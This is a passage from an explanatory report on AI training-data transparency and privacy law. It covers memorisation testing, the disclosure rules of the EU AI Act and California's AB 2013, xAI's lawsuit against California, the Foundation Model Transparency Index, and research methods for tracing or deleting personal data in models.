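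Developers can measure memorisation themselves. For the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google gave its models the beginnings of passages from their training data and counted how often the models continued them word for word or nearly so. A detection tool found no personal information in the memorised text. This suggests that a model could pass the EDPB's tests, but it doesn't show that Gemma does, because Google did not try to extract data with the kind of attack used on ChatGPT. Outsiders could not repeat the test because they do not have Google's training data.

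Courts have disagreed on a similar question in copyright law. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics that they could reproduce almost unchanged. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held that an image generator's weights were not a copy of the pictures used to train it. The evidence differed, since the Munich judges saw lyrics that the models had reproduced. Both are first-instance rulings, and neither interprets the GDPR.

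The dispute matters less for false statements than it may seem. The Norwegian complainant had no convictions, so no test of memorisation would have found the murder story in the training data. ChatGPT's answer was still a statement about an identifiable man, and Hamburg agrees that people have rights over such answers. But on Hamburg's view, he cannot ask whether the model would produce the story again.

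### What developers must publish about training data

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. It calls for the summary to be comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed, and to take trade secrets into account. The European Commission issued a template in July 2025. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market.

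California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI that is publicly available to Californians to post documentation on their websites. The federal judge in the case against the law described the documentation as a "high-level summary" covering at least twelve topics (quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026).

| Topic | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
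|---|---|---|
| Websites and other sources | The largest 10 percent of scraped domains by amount of content, with a lower limit for small firms | The sources or owners of the datasets |
| Licensed data | Whether the developer has licences from rights holders, but not from whom | Whether it bought or licensed the data |
| Size | Broad ranges | General ranges |
| Personal data | Whether it used data from its own users | Whether the datasets include personal information |

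Listing the largest domains is a compromise between publishers and artists, who wanted to know whether their work had been used, and developers, who did not want to reveal their methods to competitors. A large newspaper will probably be on the list, but the local paper that covered the plumber's trial probably won't, even if the developer copied every page of it. California's question about personal information is broader, but any developer that trains on the open web has to answer yes, so the answer doesn't tell the plumber whether the data includes information about him.

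xAI nevertheless sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and its argument that datasets are valuable precisely because they are not public. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, which protect free speech, private property and due process.

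On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026)). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. California replied in July that the law only regulates commercial speech, since it requires facts that help consumers choose between products (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). Several groups have filed briefs supporting the law, and one argues that large technology companies control what the public can learn about AI systems (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)). CAIDP, which campaigns for the law, expected a ruling on the appeal later in 2026 and reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were working to comply (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026)).

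xAI has a point that a carefully chosen mix of data can be worth copying. Which sources a developer favours, in what proportions and after what filtering may explain much of a model's quality. But a high-level summary with sizes in ranges reveals little of that. The use of Common Crawl can hardly be a secret at all, now that OpenAI has told a regulator about it in a document anyone can read. CAIDP also objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own secret. A dataset can be a trade secret as a whole even if every item in it came from someone else, so this objection is weaker as law than as a reason for requiring disclosure.

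### Scores for the developers' openness

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers publish about the general-purpose models that other products are built on. Its researchers, based mainly at Stanford, give a developer one point for each of 100 items it discloses. The items cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, as well as the model itself and its distribution and use. For the latest edition, published in December 2025, seven companies submitted their own reports and the team compiled reports on six others (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

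*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives thirteen companies an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, and the other twelve averaged about 35. xAI and the image generator Midjourney came last with 14 each. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, these two disclose nothing about the data used to build their models. The five companies in the study that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, scored in the middle.

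The fall in the average score from 58 to 40 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* overstates the decline in transparency, because the 2025 edition asked new questions and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The difference between types of company is more informative. The index reports that the four developers selling mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing what goes into their models. Business customers can ask for documentation before they sign a contract, but people whose data are in the training set have no contract to negotiate.

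A point for disclosure does not mean the information is correct or useful to an individual. A developer could score well by describing its datasets in detail and still be unable to tell a person whether their name is in them. Newer models have since replaced those covered in the latest edition, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

### What researchers can trace

Some methods can partly connect a model's answer to its sources, but the most useful ones require the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches trillions of tokens within seconds for passages that match an answer word for word. It works for the OLMo models because their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data. In the plumber's case, it might find the sentence saying he appeared at the trial. It could not show that this sentence caused the answer, and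 it would find no match for a conviction the model had made up.

Influence functions address causes more directly by estimating how much the probability of an answer would change if a particular passage had counted for more in training. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied them to models with up to 52 billion weights. The estimates are approximate and require a lot of computation, so the paper compared only a selection of passages. Such estimates could show a regulator that the article about the trial was a more likely source of the false claim than a report about another plumber.

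Without the training data, it is hard to establish even whether a model was trained on a particular text. Membership inference tests look for signs of this in the model's predictions, since models tend to assign higher probability to text they were trained on. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan and colleagues found that in most settings such tests did barely better than guessing. A successful extraction attack gives stronger proof because the model outputs the text itself, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the model has memorized nothing.

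Interpretability research examines the calculations inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the steps by which one of the company's models produced its answers. By default, the model tended to respond that it did not know. Familiar names suppressed this response, and when the model had few facts about a person with a familiar name, it sometimes gave a made-up answer. This may be how a chatbot comes to describe a witness as a convict. The researchers got a satisfactory picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their method cannot identify the web page that an answer was based on.

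It is also hard to confirm that a fact has been deleted from a model. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) edited facts out of a model, then attacked it and recovered them 38 percent of the time. Their model was much smaller than those behind today's chatbots, so the rate may not carry over. Still, a developer that reports a deletion should be able to say how it tested the result. A supervisory authority can order the developer to run such tests on its own weights and training data, because trade secrecy is no defence against an inspection. The Irish authority now has this role for ChatGPT.
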